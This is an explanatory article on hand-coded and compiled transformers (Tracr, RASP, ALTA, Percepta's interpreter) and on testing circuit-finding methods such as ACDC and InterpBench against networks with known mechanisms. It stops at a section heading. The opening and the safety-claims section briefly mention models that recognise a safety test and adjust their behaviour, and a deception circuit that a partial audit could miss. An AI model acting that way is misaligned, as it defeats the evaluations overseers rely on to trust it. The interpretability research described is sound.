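# What Hand-Built and Compiled Neural Networks Can and Cannot Teach About Alignment

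## Transparent networks and the kinds of lesson drawn from them

A transparent network is a neural network whose mechanism is fully known because people wrote its weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) by hand or used a compiler to generate them from a readable program. Most are tiny and do one job, such as sorting a list. The large language models behind commercial chatbots instead get their weights from automatic training, and nobody, including the companies that train them, can fully explain how they produce their output.

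That gap matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because a model can pass a safety test for reasons that stop applying once the test is over. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, discusses models that recognise a test and adjust their behaviour to it.

Researchers can use transparent networks to test methods for explaining networks in cases where they already know the answer, and to see for certain what a given arrangement of weights can do. It is much less clear how much of this carries over to a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day), and the answer depends heavily on the specific claim.

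### Weights and training

A neural network does a lot of simple arithmetic in sequence. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and usually applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The outputs become the inputs to the next layer of units.

The smallest possible network has one weight, w, and outputs w times its input. Suppose the right output for an input of 2 is 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2, which is 4 too low, so the squared error (the "loss") is 16. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if w moved slightly, here −16 per unit of w, and moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, w becomes 2.6, the output 5.2 and the loss 0.64. A few more steps bring w very close to 3. Ordinary training does this for billions of weights at once, over enormous numbers of examples.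 The people running it choose the examples and the loss, but not the weights.

Someone who sees that the rule is "multiply by three" can skip all this and write 3. Neural networks began this way. McCulloch and Pitts set each connection by hand in their small networks, which computed functions of logic, as Mehta, Singh and colleagues recall in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026).

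Training a network and writing its weights by hand do not always give the same result. The slope in the example is twice the error times the input, so if the input is zero in every training example, the slope is also zero and the weight never changes. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Spec2Weights* that, in general, a network cannot learn to use an input that is never active in training, however much more data of the same kind it gets. A calendar network with a separate input for each century therefore cannot learn to use the input for a century missing from its training dates. A person writing the weights can still set the one for that input, because the calendar rules cover the missing century too.

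### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. Layers read from it and add to it; they do not overwrite it. If h is the stream before a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the layer computes

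h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. A head scores how relevant other positions are to the current one, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of information from those positions to the current one. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position separately.

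*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network that uses both an MLP and an attention head. At each position, the network outputs the fraction of letters so far that are x. For the input x, a, c, x, the correct outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The residual stream has 14 numbers per position. Twelve encode the input, mainly the letter and its position, and two start out empty. The whole computation takes two steps. First, the MLP processes each position separately and writes 1 in the first empty slot if the letter is x and 0 if not, so across the four positions that slot holds 1, 0, 0, 1. The attention head then averages this slot over the current and all earlier positions, weighting them equally, and writes the result in the last slot. At the fourth position, this gives (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1/2.

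### What counts as an explanation

Researchers have all the weights of a trained network, but no explanation of how it works like the one in the previous paragraph. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover one by finding which internal computations produce a behaviour and checking the answer by intervening on them.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. "This letter is x" is a feature of the fraction network, and it has its own slot. Features in trained networks rarely do. Researchers often find a feature as a direction in the activations (the values the network computes on a given input), spread over many numbers, and a single number may respond to several unrelated things.

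One proposed reason is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. Two dimensions can hold three features if the features' directions lie 120 degrees apart. When one feature is present, reading along either of the other two directions gives −1/2 where it should give 0, and a ReLU removes the negative value. The scheme works well if the features seldom occur together. Barez and colleagues point out that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, since units can respond to several things for other reasons.

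A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a given behaviour. In the fraction network it consists of the MLP, the attention head and the slots they use; the slots for letters other than x play no part. The usual way to test a proposed circuit is ablation, which means removing or replacing an internal activation to see how the output changes. Set the "is x" slot to zero everywhere, and every answer drops to zero. Researchers also substitute an average value, or the value from a different input. If M is the network's performance on the behaviour, averaged over inputs, and S is the proposed circuit, then Barez and colleagues define two scores:

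necessity = 1 − M(S ablated) / M(intact)

sufficiency = M(everything except S ablated) / M(intact)

An ideal circuit scores 1 on both. Real ones typically account for 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, by the survey's estimate.

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the computation a network performs, beyond matching its outputs. Suppose someone says the fraction network counts the x's, then divides by the position. This explanation predicts every output correctly, but it is wrong because the network takes an average and never stores a count. Testing inputs and outputs would not expose the mistake. With a transparent network, people can compare the explanation with the mechanism they already know is there.

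### From written weights to trained ones

Several options lie between writing every weight and training every weight. Roughly, the more of the mechanism people fix in advance, the more they know about the resulting network, but the less it resembles the models they care about.

Hand-coded networks, whose weights a person sets directly, are at one end. Since late 2026, language models have also set such weights. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra write small game-playing networks from scratch. These outplayed networks trained for 100 million steps. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) defines this kind of work by the rule that the language model writes the weights without gradient training or fitting them to data.

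Hand-coding works very well where someone already knows an algorithm. Mehta and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 write transformers for 13 algorithmic tasks, twice each, and all 26 runs reached 100% on new examples. The network for greatest common divisors replaces a pair of numbers (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)) 1,000 times, using the same block of three ReLU units each time. Hand-coding works less well on language. The best network for judging whether a sentence is positive or negative uses 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a rule that flips positive evidence after a negation, which is readable but crude. On handwritten digits, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) found that the networks Astra wrote got about 49% right, against 96.7% for a trained network of the same architecture.

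Weights written by a language model are transparent only if someone can follow them. Mehta and colleagues tested this by giving a fresh session of the model a description of each network, at most 200 words long, and asking it to rebuild the network. Every rebuilt algorithmic network again scored 100%. A network can also be wrong even when its mechanism is known. One of the written networks that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined got every day of the week wrong by one day because its author had used a constant of 4 instead of 5, and changing that number fixed the error.

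Compiled networks get their weights from a program. The best-known compiler is Tracr, which Google DeepMind released in 2023 and which translates programs in RASP, a small language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. Tracr produced the fraction network. The program serves as ground truth, and every number in the residual stream has a label. But compiled networks are less realistic, because Tracr reserves separate space in the stream for each variable through every layer, while trained networks probably share it. Lindner and colleagues expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model.

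Semi-synthetic networks are meant to recover some of the realism that hand-built and compiled networks lack. Researchers choose a mechanism, then train a new network by gradient descent to follow it. The resulting weights and activations are close to those of naturally trained transformers, according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026). But researchers know the mechanism only to the extent that training succeeded in imposing it, and a network trained without that constraint might have learned a different one.

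Constrained networks learn their own mechanism under a restriction that makes it easier to read, such as forcing nearly all weights to zero. Researchers still have to find the mechanism, but they have far fewer connections to search. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are much smaller when under 1% of the weights are active, but that performance falls, training needs substantially more computing power, and the benefit is hard to preserve beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

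Ordinarily trained networks are capable, but they come without a known correct explanation to check findings against. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) finds no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real-world transformers. Even careful study of small networks does not always settle how they work. Barez and colleagues recount how one team explained networks trained on group operations (a kind of abstract arithmetic), a second team called that explanation incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed that both were incomplete.

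### Four claims, and the evidence each needs

People draw at least four different conclusions from transparent networks:

- a network can compute a certain thing;
- an interpretability method works, or fails;
- trained models use the same mechanism;
- a model is safe.

The easiest lesson to establish is that a network can compute something, because one working example is enough. The fraction network proves that one MLP and one attention head can track a running fraction. Showing that no network of some kind can do a task requires a mathematical proof, since failing to build one is only weak evidence. Extending a positive result to a frontier model requires checking that the construction still works despite the differences between the two networks. Tracr's transformers, for instance, lack layer normalisation. Number formats also matter. A maze-solving network that Bhattacharjee and colleagues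 proved exact in 32-bit arithmetic starts to make errors at 684 steps in 16-bit arithmetic. Even if the construction still works, it shows only that a frontier model could work this way. Gradient descent might never find such weights, and the missing century shows that it sometimes cannot.

An interpretability method's failure on a compiled network is more informative than its success. If a method gives a wrong account of such a simple network, there is reason to doubt it on anything harder. If it succeeds, it may have done so because the test was easy, since each feature in a compiled network lines up with its own slots and a method can exploit that. Lindner and colleagues call such tests "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". They also allow that some methods might depend on properties that only real models have, so even failure is not quite conclusive. Before trusting a method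 on a frontier model, researchers would want it to keep working as the test networks acquire superposition and learned weights, and then to correctly predict the effects of interventions on the frontier model itself.

Whether trained models use the same mechanism as a built one depends on what "same" means. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, separates five senses. Components in two models might do the same job, emerge at the same stage of training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights. Even in favourable conditions, models can match in one sense and differ in another. Trott studied attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in four sizes of Pythia, a small language model, with each size trained from nine random starting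 points. The heads appeared at about the same point in training in all the models, after some 2 billion tokens of text, but their positions in the network varied considerably more.

A hand-written network has no training history to compare with a trained network's, and the counting explanation showed that matching outputs proves little about whether the two work the same way. Researchers would need to locate the corresponding components inside the frontier model and show that they are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, compared with random components of the same size. A stronger test would be to replace the trained components with hand-coded ones and see whether the model still works. Lindner and colleagues cite a case in which Nanda and colleagues did this to a small transformer trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) and its performance improved, which is strong evidence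 about how that particular transformer works.

Showing that a network is safe requires much more, because the claim has to hold on inputs nobody has tried and is usually that something is absent. For 12 of 15 written networks, Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that the output is right on every input in a stated domain, and one of those domains contains 10¹⁶ inputs. A better guarantee is hard to imagine, but it holds only within the domain. Their shortest-path network outputs 4,096 for every distance above 4,096, with no warning. It also helps that "shortest path" has an exact definition, which "safe" lacks.

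A comparable claim about a frontier model would need a definition of unsafe behaviour precise enough to check, a range of inputs that includes whatever users will type, and an explanation that covers essentially all of the model's computation. The explanation would also have to be faithful to the model itself, since a simplified stand-in can produce the same outputs by a different algorithm. Current methods explain only a fraction of what a model does. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports finding no circuit for deception, even though such a circuit could still be in the other 70%.

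## How a program is turned into transformer weights

The fraction network started out as three lines of RASP:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr turns programs into transformer weights without any training. Each step is mechanical, so researchers can be sure what the resulting network does. The same steps also make it look quite unlike a trained network.

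### The RASP language

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, short for Restricted Access Sequence Processing, to describe what a transformer computes without going into its weights. Access is restricted in that a program can only move information in ways that a transformer's layers can.

Nearly everything in a RASP program is a sequence of the same length as the input. Two sequences are built in: "tokens", which is the input itself, and "indices", which numbers the positions from 0. For the input "hello", "tokens" is h, e, l, l, o and "indices" is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. The programmer builds new sequences from old ones using rules called sequence operations, or s-ops.

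Elementwise operations work on each position separately. On "hello", indices + 1 gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and tokens == "l" is true only at the third and fourth positions. These operations correspond to the MLP.

Two operations, select and aggregate, move information between positions. Select compares a value at each position with a value at every position and records a yes or no for each pair in a table called a selector. In the fraction program, the selector marks the current position and all earlier ones. Aggregate then averages a sequence's values over the marked positions, so with this selector the values 10, 20, 30 become 10, 15, 20. Together the two operations correspond to an attention head, with select determining where the head attends and aggregate determining what information it retrieves.

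RASP also has an operation called selector_width, which counts the marked positions. If a selector marks every position holding the same letter as the current one, its width on "hello" is 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

Some ordinary programs cannot be written in RASP. For example, it has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers. Restrictions like this let the compiler work out how many layers and heads a program needs. Weiss and colleagues wrote a program that checks two kinds of brackets independently, so that "([)]" counts as balanced. It needs two layers and three heads, the same as a transformer that other researchers had designed by hand for the task.

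The 2021 compiler produced only this plan of layers, heads and attention patterns. To get a working network for a harder counting task, Weiss and colleagues trained one to match the program's attention patterns as well as give correct answers. It reached 99.9% accuracy.

### Tracr's six steps

Tracr goes further and produces the weights. For the fraction program, the steps are as follows.

1. Tracr traces the program and builds a graph of which operation depends on which. Here is_x depends on the tokens, the selector depends on the indices, and frac_prevs depends on both.
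2. It works out which values each sequence might take. is_x is always 0 or 1. With at most four letters, frac_prevs can only be 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 or 1. Tracr can make such lists because the user fixes the alphabet and the maximum length beforehand.
3. It translates each operation separately, using a library of ready-made parts. is_x becomes a small MLP and frac_prevs becomes an attention head.
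4. It assigns the parts to layers in an order that respects the dependencies. Tracr's transformers always alternate attention and MLP layers, starting with attention, so this one begins with an attention layer that does nothing and ends with an MLP that does nothing.
5. It gives every variable its own space in the residual stream and connects the parts.
6. It merges parts that run side by side and writes out the final weight matrices.

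The result is the fraction network with its 14-dimensional residual stream. Besides the slots for letters and positions, the input part has one for a marker that Tracr puts at the start of every sequence and one that always contains 1. At the "a" in x, a, c, x, the slots for "the letter is a" and "the position is 1" both hold 1.Once the MLP has filled in is_x as 1, 0, 0, 1, the attention head computes a weighted sum of those four numbers at each position:

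| Current position | Attention to x, a, c, x | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| a | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 1/2 |
| c | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 1/3 |
| x | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 |

The zeros in the table are very slightly wrong. A transformer turns attention scores into weights with the softmax function,

weight on position j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all positions,

which never gives exactly zero. Tracr gets close by making the scores far apart. By default, a selected position scores 100 and an unselected one 0. The start marker scores 50, so that a head whose selector marks nothing has somewhere harmless to attend. At the "a", this leaves about 10⁻²² of the attention on the start marker and about 10⁻⁴⁴ on each unselected letter. Ordinary rounding errors are far larger.

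### Counting with an average

Attention takes averages, which makes counting awkward. If a head averages a row of ones, it gets 1 however many there are.

Tracr's solution uses the start marker. The compiler gives the marker the same score as the selected positions and has the head read 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else. If the selector marks w positions, the head divides its attention equally among w + 1 places, and its output is

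x = 1 / (1 + w).

The MLP that follows inverts this to recover the count:

w = 1/x − 1.

Sorting uses this trick to count, for each number, how many others are smaller. In the list 7, 2, 5, the head at the 7 splits its attention equally among the 2, the 5 and the start marker, so it outputs 1/3, which the MLP converts to 2. A second attention head then moves the 7 to position 2, the last place when counting from 0.

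An MLP built from ReLU units cannot calculate 1/x exactly for every x, but it only has to be right for the values that can occur, which Tracr listed in step 2. The MLP sorts x into narrow buckets around 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and outputs the matching whole number. The buckets quickly get closer together as the count rises, and x changes by only about 0.0001 between a count of 99 and a count of 100.

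Tracr's networks have a maximum input length, and some of their arithmetic is approximate. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) avoids the approximation by using C-RASP, a more restricted language that compiles exactly into transformers with ordinary softmax attention.

Tracr also has to leave out RASP's option to join two selectors with "or", which marks positions that meet either condition. Attention should be split evenly among those positions, but adding the two sets of scores gives 2 to a position that meets both conditions and 1 to a position that meets only one. After Tracr multiplies the scores by 100, the softmax gives practically all the attention to the position that scored 2. Lindner and colleagues prove that, special cases aside, no choice of scores for a single head solves this when the variables are stored in separate parts of the residual stream. A programmer can get around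 the problem by creating one variable for every combination of values, but two variables with ten values each then take up 100 dimensions instead of 20.

### How compiled networks differ from trained ones

Tracr's design choices make its networks unlike trained transformers in at least five ways:

- Every variable has its own orthogonal space in the residual stream, even in layers that have no use for it.
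- Attention is close to all-or-nothing. Selected positions share it equally and the rest get practically none, whereas a trained head can attend to some positions a little more than others.
- Most of the weights are zero, because each part only touches the few variables it needs.
- There is no layer normalisation.
- The output is a single answer. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and its circuits often work by nudging some of those probabilities up or down, which RASP has no way to express.

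The missing normalisation matters because normalisation divides the residual stream at each position by a measure of its overall size. A 1 in the is_x slot might therefore reach the next layer as 0.5 at one position and 0.01 at another, and any part that checks whether the slot is above a fixed threshold will fail. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) reports that this scaling factor varies more than 250-fold in pretrained language models.

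Because of these differences, Lindner and colleagues regard passing tests on compiled models as only a minimum requirement. One easy way to make the tests harder is to rotate the residual stream, which spreads each variable over many numbers without changing the computation, but this leaves the other differences in place. Compressing the stream with gradient descent makes the model more realistic still, but the compressed network may no longer follow the original program.

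### Adding loops

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) added loops by compiling programs to transformers whose layers all have the same weights, so each additional layer repeats the same step.

One of their programs computes parity, meaning whether a row of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Each position stores a parity, which starts out as its own bit, and a flag for whether it is finished. At the start only the first position is finished. On every pass, each unfinished position checks its left neighbour. If the neighbour has finished, the position flips its own parity when the neighbour's is 1, then marks itself as finished. For the input 1, 0, 1, the stored parities develop like this:

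| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After one pass | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After two passes | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The final 0 means the number of 1s is even. A row of N bits takes N − 1 passes, and the network can stop by itself when every position has finished.

ALTA also handles operations that combine many variables better than Tracr does. Tracr uses a lookup table with an entry for every combination of values, so recognising ten-letter words would take 26¹⁰ entries, or about 140 trillion. ALTA uses if-then rules instead, so it needs only one rule per word in the vocabulary. Shaw and colleagues used the language to write programs for addition and for SCAN, a test of whether a system can handle new combinations of familiar commands. Like Tracr, ALTA lacks layer normalisation and does not support probabilistic output.

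### Percepta's interpreter and other built-in computers

A different approach is to build a general-purpose computer into the weights and supply the program as input. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues) does this with a transformer that runs in a loop, using ten layers to carry out a single instruction (subtract, then jump if the result is not positive), which is enough in principle for any computation. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) fits 22 instructions into eight layers, also with every weight set analytically. The same weights can play Snake or solve a Sudoku, depending on the program they receive. Loom stores data as +1s and −1s, and its last layer restores them to exactly those values on every pass so that rounding errors cannot build up.

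The best-known example comes from Percepta, an AI company. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a transformer containing an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set into which programmers can translate C code. The transformer has seven layers and only 36 numbers per position, and it writes out each step of the program as tokens. To add 3 and 5, it writes a 3, a 5 and an 8, outputs the 8 and halts. Tzamos reports runs of millions of steps and a correct solution to a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes.

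A transformer cannot change tokens it has already written, so a program's memory has to consist of lookups into the past. Percepta's network does this with attention in two dimensions. A value stored at address j gets the key (2j, −j²), and a lookup of address i uses the query (i, 1). The attention score is the product of the two:

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)².

The score is highest when the stored address j equals the requested address i. In a lookup of address 3, for example, addresses 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8. The head takes only the highest-scoring entry, whereas an ordinary softmax would blend in some of the neighbours. Using only two dimensions allows a geometric shortcut that finds the best match without scoring every past token, so the time per lookup grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens so far.

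Percepta compiled these weights rather than training them, though this is not obvious from the post. Tzamos writes that the model "learns an interpreter", which sounds like training, but also mentions "compilation machinery" for generating the weights. Percepta's code page is clearer, describing the software there as a way to "compile programs directly into transformer weights". *MLX Python port of Percepta's transformer-vm*, an independent copy, likewise lists "analytical weight construction" among the parts of the original still to be copied.

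Sah classes the network as a dedicated virtual machine, meaning a software imitation of a computer; it is not a language model, despite the post's title. It is transparent in a narrower sense than the fraction network. Someone who understood every weight would know how the network runs any WebAssembly program, but to predict what it will do next, they would also have to understand the program, which could be arbitrarily obscure.

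### Compiling into real language models

In November 2026, Sah described adding compiled circuits for six-digit arithmetic to two pretrained language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, without any gradient training. The circuits use their own added dimensions in the residual stream, so they do not share space with the model's existing features.

Sah deals with normalisation by storing a reference number alongside each value. Normalisation multiplies both by the same unknown factor, so dividing the value by the reference number cancels the factor. On six-digit arithmetic, the Granite version scored 99.17% and the Qwen version 100%. Running the compiled part of the Granite version at higher numerical precision raised its score to 100% too. So later compilers can handle normalisation, which Tracr and ALTA left out as a simplification, but doing so requires considerably more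 complicated circuits.

*LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) reports that another project, Qwenputer, compiled a complete 32-bit processor into extra layers of Qwen3.5-4B. Chawla and Dhiman's own system puts a small story-writing model inside Qwen3.5-0.8B. In their test runs, the compiled story-writer produced the same text, character for character, as the standalone version.

The story-writer got its 5.7 million nonzero weights from training on stories, and no one wrote a readable program for it, so it doesn't contradict the prediction by Lindner and colleagues that nobody will compile a full language model. Compiling it produced an exact copy of something that was already hard to understand. A compiler can guarantee that a network matches its source, but the network is only easy to understand if the source is. Sah's arithmetic circuits do have a readable source, but the rest of the host model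 is as hard to understand as before.

### What a construction proves

A successful construction proves that, for a given architecture, at least one setting of the weights gives the right output on every input within the stated limits. It also shows that the task requires no more layers and heads than the construction uses, although a cleverer program might need fewer.

This makes constructions useful for refuting claims that transformers cannot do something. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) describes RASP's main purpose as providing a lower bound on the algorithms that transformers can implement. For example, ALTA's program shows that transformers that can repeat a layer as often as needed can compute parity on long inputs, even if trained transformers keep failing at it. This result does not extend to a standard transformer, because the program's N − 1 passes would require N − 1 layers, and a standard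 transformer has a fixed number of layers however long the input is.

Failing to write a RASP or ALTA program for a task is poor evidence that transformers cannot do the task. Shaw and colleagues note that the ALTA compiler can produce only a relatively small part of the space of possible weights.

Constructing weights that implement a program also doesn't show whether training would find them. Weiss and colleagues found that ordinary training only "occasionally" arrived at the same solution as their program. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) introduces RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP intended for programs that transformers can learn as well as represent.

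*Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com) describes how a software architect had an AI system build a small-scale version of Percepta's interpreter in a day and a half. The compiled version had 12 instructions and 964 parameters, and it matched a conventional interpreter token for token on every test program. The AI system also tried to train a transformer to do the same job, but the trained version got at most 39 of 50 programs completely right. It learned to fetch the right numbers from memory but not to add them reliably. The post attributes this failure to gradient descent, because the compiled version had already shown that a transformer could do the addition. However, this was one informal attempt, and a better training setup might well have succeeded.

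## Testing circuit-finding methods on networks with known circuits

Before anyone compiled a transformer, people were testing analysis methods on machines they already understood. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. Engineers know what every part of the chip does, and a simulator reproduces the state of each of its 3,510 transistors. A good method should recover something like the textbook account, in which the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and changes its internal registers or sends out a result.

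The methods fell well short of that. Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time, which is a form of ablation, and checked whether the chip could still start three video games. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of another 1,565 stopped none. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game. But the transistors only carry out simple functions, such as adding bits, that have nothing to do with any particular game, so it would be misleading to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor".

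Other methods were misleading in other ways. The activity of a few transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical test of which regions influence which correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps results, but missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Compressing all the activity into six components picked out the chip's clock and its read-write signal. Both are real, but they do little to explain how the chip processes information.

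Jonas and Kording accept that brains differ from processors, but argue that many of the differences make the processor easier to analyse, since it is smaller, has no randomness and allows any experiment. They conclude that if a method fails on the processor, there is little reason to trust it on brains. They also suspect that starting a game is too broad a behaviour to study, and that removing transistors might have taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation.

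### Finding circuits automatically

Researchers who look for circuits in language models choose narrow behaviours. A common choice is indirect object identification, where the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". They also need a contrasting input, such as the same sentence with a third name in place of the second "John", so that neither Mary nor John is the obvious answer. In activation patching, they run the model on the first sentence but overwrite one internal activation with its value from the second. If the output changes a lot, that activation matters for the behaviour.

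Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph whose edges run from the output of one component to the input of a later one. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, has about 32,000 of these edges. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, patching one edge at a time. Let D measure how far the predictions of the remaining circuit are from those of the full model. ACDC deletes the edge for good if

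D(without the edge) − D(with the edge) < τ,

where τ is a threshold that the user picks. In one task, GPT-2 Small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges for this task, and earlier researchers had found every one of them by hand.

ACDC has to run the model again for each edge it tests. Attribution patching is much faster because it estimates the effect of every edge from the slope of the performance measure:

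estimated effect = (patched value − original value) × slope at the original value.

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching each activation in the model using only two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate is exact if the measure changes linearly with the activation, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose the measure equals the activation up to 1 and then stays flat, and patching changes the activation from 3 to 0. The measure falls from 1 to 0, but the estimated effect is zero because it is based on the slope at 3, which is zero.

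A variant that uses integrated gradients averages the slope at several points between the two values. In this example, the slope is 1 for a third of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying this by the change of 3 gives the correct answer, 1.

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared attribution patching's plain estimates with exact patching results in a small trained transformer and found them only weakly related (R² = 0.27). Attribution patching still recovered circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks.

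People identified those circuits in earlier studies, though, and nobody knows how accurate they are. Conmy and colleagues warn that such circuits probably include unnecessary edges and leave out important ones. A later check on the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small found components outside it with larger effects than some inside it. Patching the first MLP changed the answer 99.9% of the time, yet the original study had not examined that component. A method could therefore score lower for correctly including a component that the earlier study missed.

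### The first tests on Tracr networks

Compiled networks avoid this problem. Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on two of them, the fraction network and a Tracr network that reverses a list. They scored how well ACDC separated the circuit's edges from the other edges, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.5. They also tried two kinds of ablation, replacing activations either with those from another input or with zeros.

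| Task | Type of network | ACDC with swapped activations | ACDC with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of x's | Tracr | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| List reversal | Tracr | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Python documentation | Trained | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| Number above 17 | Trained | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Indirect object | Trained | 0.869 | 0.539 |

ACDC recovered both Tracr-compiled circuits perfectly when it used zero ablation. But zero ablation made it perform worse on all three trained networks, so relying on the Tracr results would have led to the wrong choice of ablation for them.

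Zeros probably work so well on Tracr networks because unused components there already output exactly zero, so setting them to zero changes nothing. Unused components in trained networks rarely output exactly zero. Swapping can make some components of a compiled network look irrelevant because they depend only on position, which is the same in every input, so a swap leaves them unchanged. Conmy and colleagues randomised the position information in the contrasting inputs to address this, but ACDC still did poorly.

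The type of ablation also affected which method looked best. On indirect object identification, ACDC ranked first of three methods when the ablation swapped activations, but when it set them to zero, ACDC fell to a distant second, behind a method that ranks components by their gradients.

Another test used networks with scrambled weights, which have no circuit for the task. The third method, subnetwork probing, uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, with a penalty for keeping many. When the outputs of removed components were replaced with zeros, both subnetwork probing and the gradient ranking improved their scores on the scrambled networks, which suggests that they are somewhat prone to finding circuits that do not exist.

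### Training a network to follow a known circuit

*INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of semi-synthetic networks for testing circuit-finding methods. It builds on interchange intervention training, a technique that uses patching during training as well as afterwards.

The researchers assign each step of a program to a component of the new network. They pick two inputs, a base and a source, and run the program on the base input, but give one step the value it would have on the source input. They make the same swap in the corresponding component of the network, and use gradient descent to adjust the weights until the network's output matches the program's. If this works for every step and many pairs of inputs, the chosen components behave like the steps assigned to them.

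The technique has a loophole because components outside the circuit can cancel each other out. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a three-component network that should compute 3x + 2. Only one component is supposed to be in the circuit. Suppose it outputs 3x + 2, the other two output x and −x, and the network adds all three. For x = 4, the total is 14 + 4 − 4 = 14, which is correct. If the circuit component's value is then replaced with its value for x = 1, the total becomes 5 + 4 − 4 = 5. This matches the program's result, so the network passes.

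But the other two components also affect the output. Swapping in the second component's value for x = 1 gives 14 + 1 − 4 = 11. A circuit-finding method that reported this component as important would be correct, but it would be marked wrong when scored against the answer key.

Strict interchange intervention training closes the loophole by patching components outside the circuit too. For a base input b, a source input s and a component U outside the circuit, it adds a penalty, the strictness loss:

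Loss(correct output for b, network's output for b with U's value taken from s).

In the example, the penalty compares 11 with 14 and pushes the second component towards giving the same output for every x. A third loss rewards correct answers without interventions. Gupta and colleagues found that without the strictness loss, components outside the intended circuits often had large effects. With it, swapping such a component almost never changed the output, though in the worst case among the 16 main networks it did so 9% of the time.

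A smaller loophole remains, because the circuit component could output 3x while another component always outputs 2. Swapping that 2 for the component's value on another input gives 2 again, so there is no penalty. Replacing it with zero, however, changes the network's output from 14 to 12 when x is 4.

Something like this seems to happen in practice. In a network that compares the fractions of opening and closing brackets, setting a typical component outside the circuit to zero changed the output 75% of the time. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the circuits are "not entirely true", but they note that many researchers consider this method, called zero ablation, unreliable.

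Replacing everything outside the circuit with its average value also caused trouble, and only seven of the 16 networks kept more than 90% accuracy. None of the fraction network's outputs stayed within 0.05 of the original, though 84% stayed within 0.25. Replacing so many activations at once can disrupt any network, so these results do not prove that the circuits are wrong, but they do make these circuits a less certain answer key than Tracr's.

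The full collection has 86 networks. One follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit, and the other 85 follow Tracr programs. Gupta and colleagues generated 26 of these programs by prompting GPT-4. The other 59 came from TracrBench, a 2024 collection that Thurnherr and Scheurer produced with help from language models. The tasks are small, such as removing repeated tokens, flagging spam by keyword or checking whether numbers are prime. The main networks have up to four attention heads per layer, so that some heads can be left out of the circuit. Most of these networks took one to eight hours to train on one graphics card.

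### How the methods ranked

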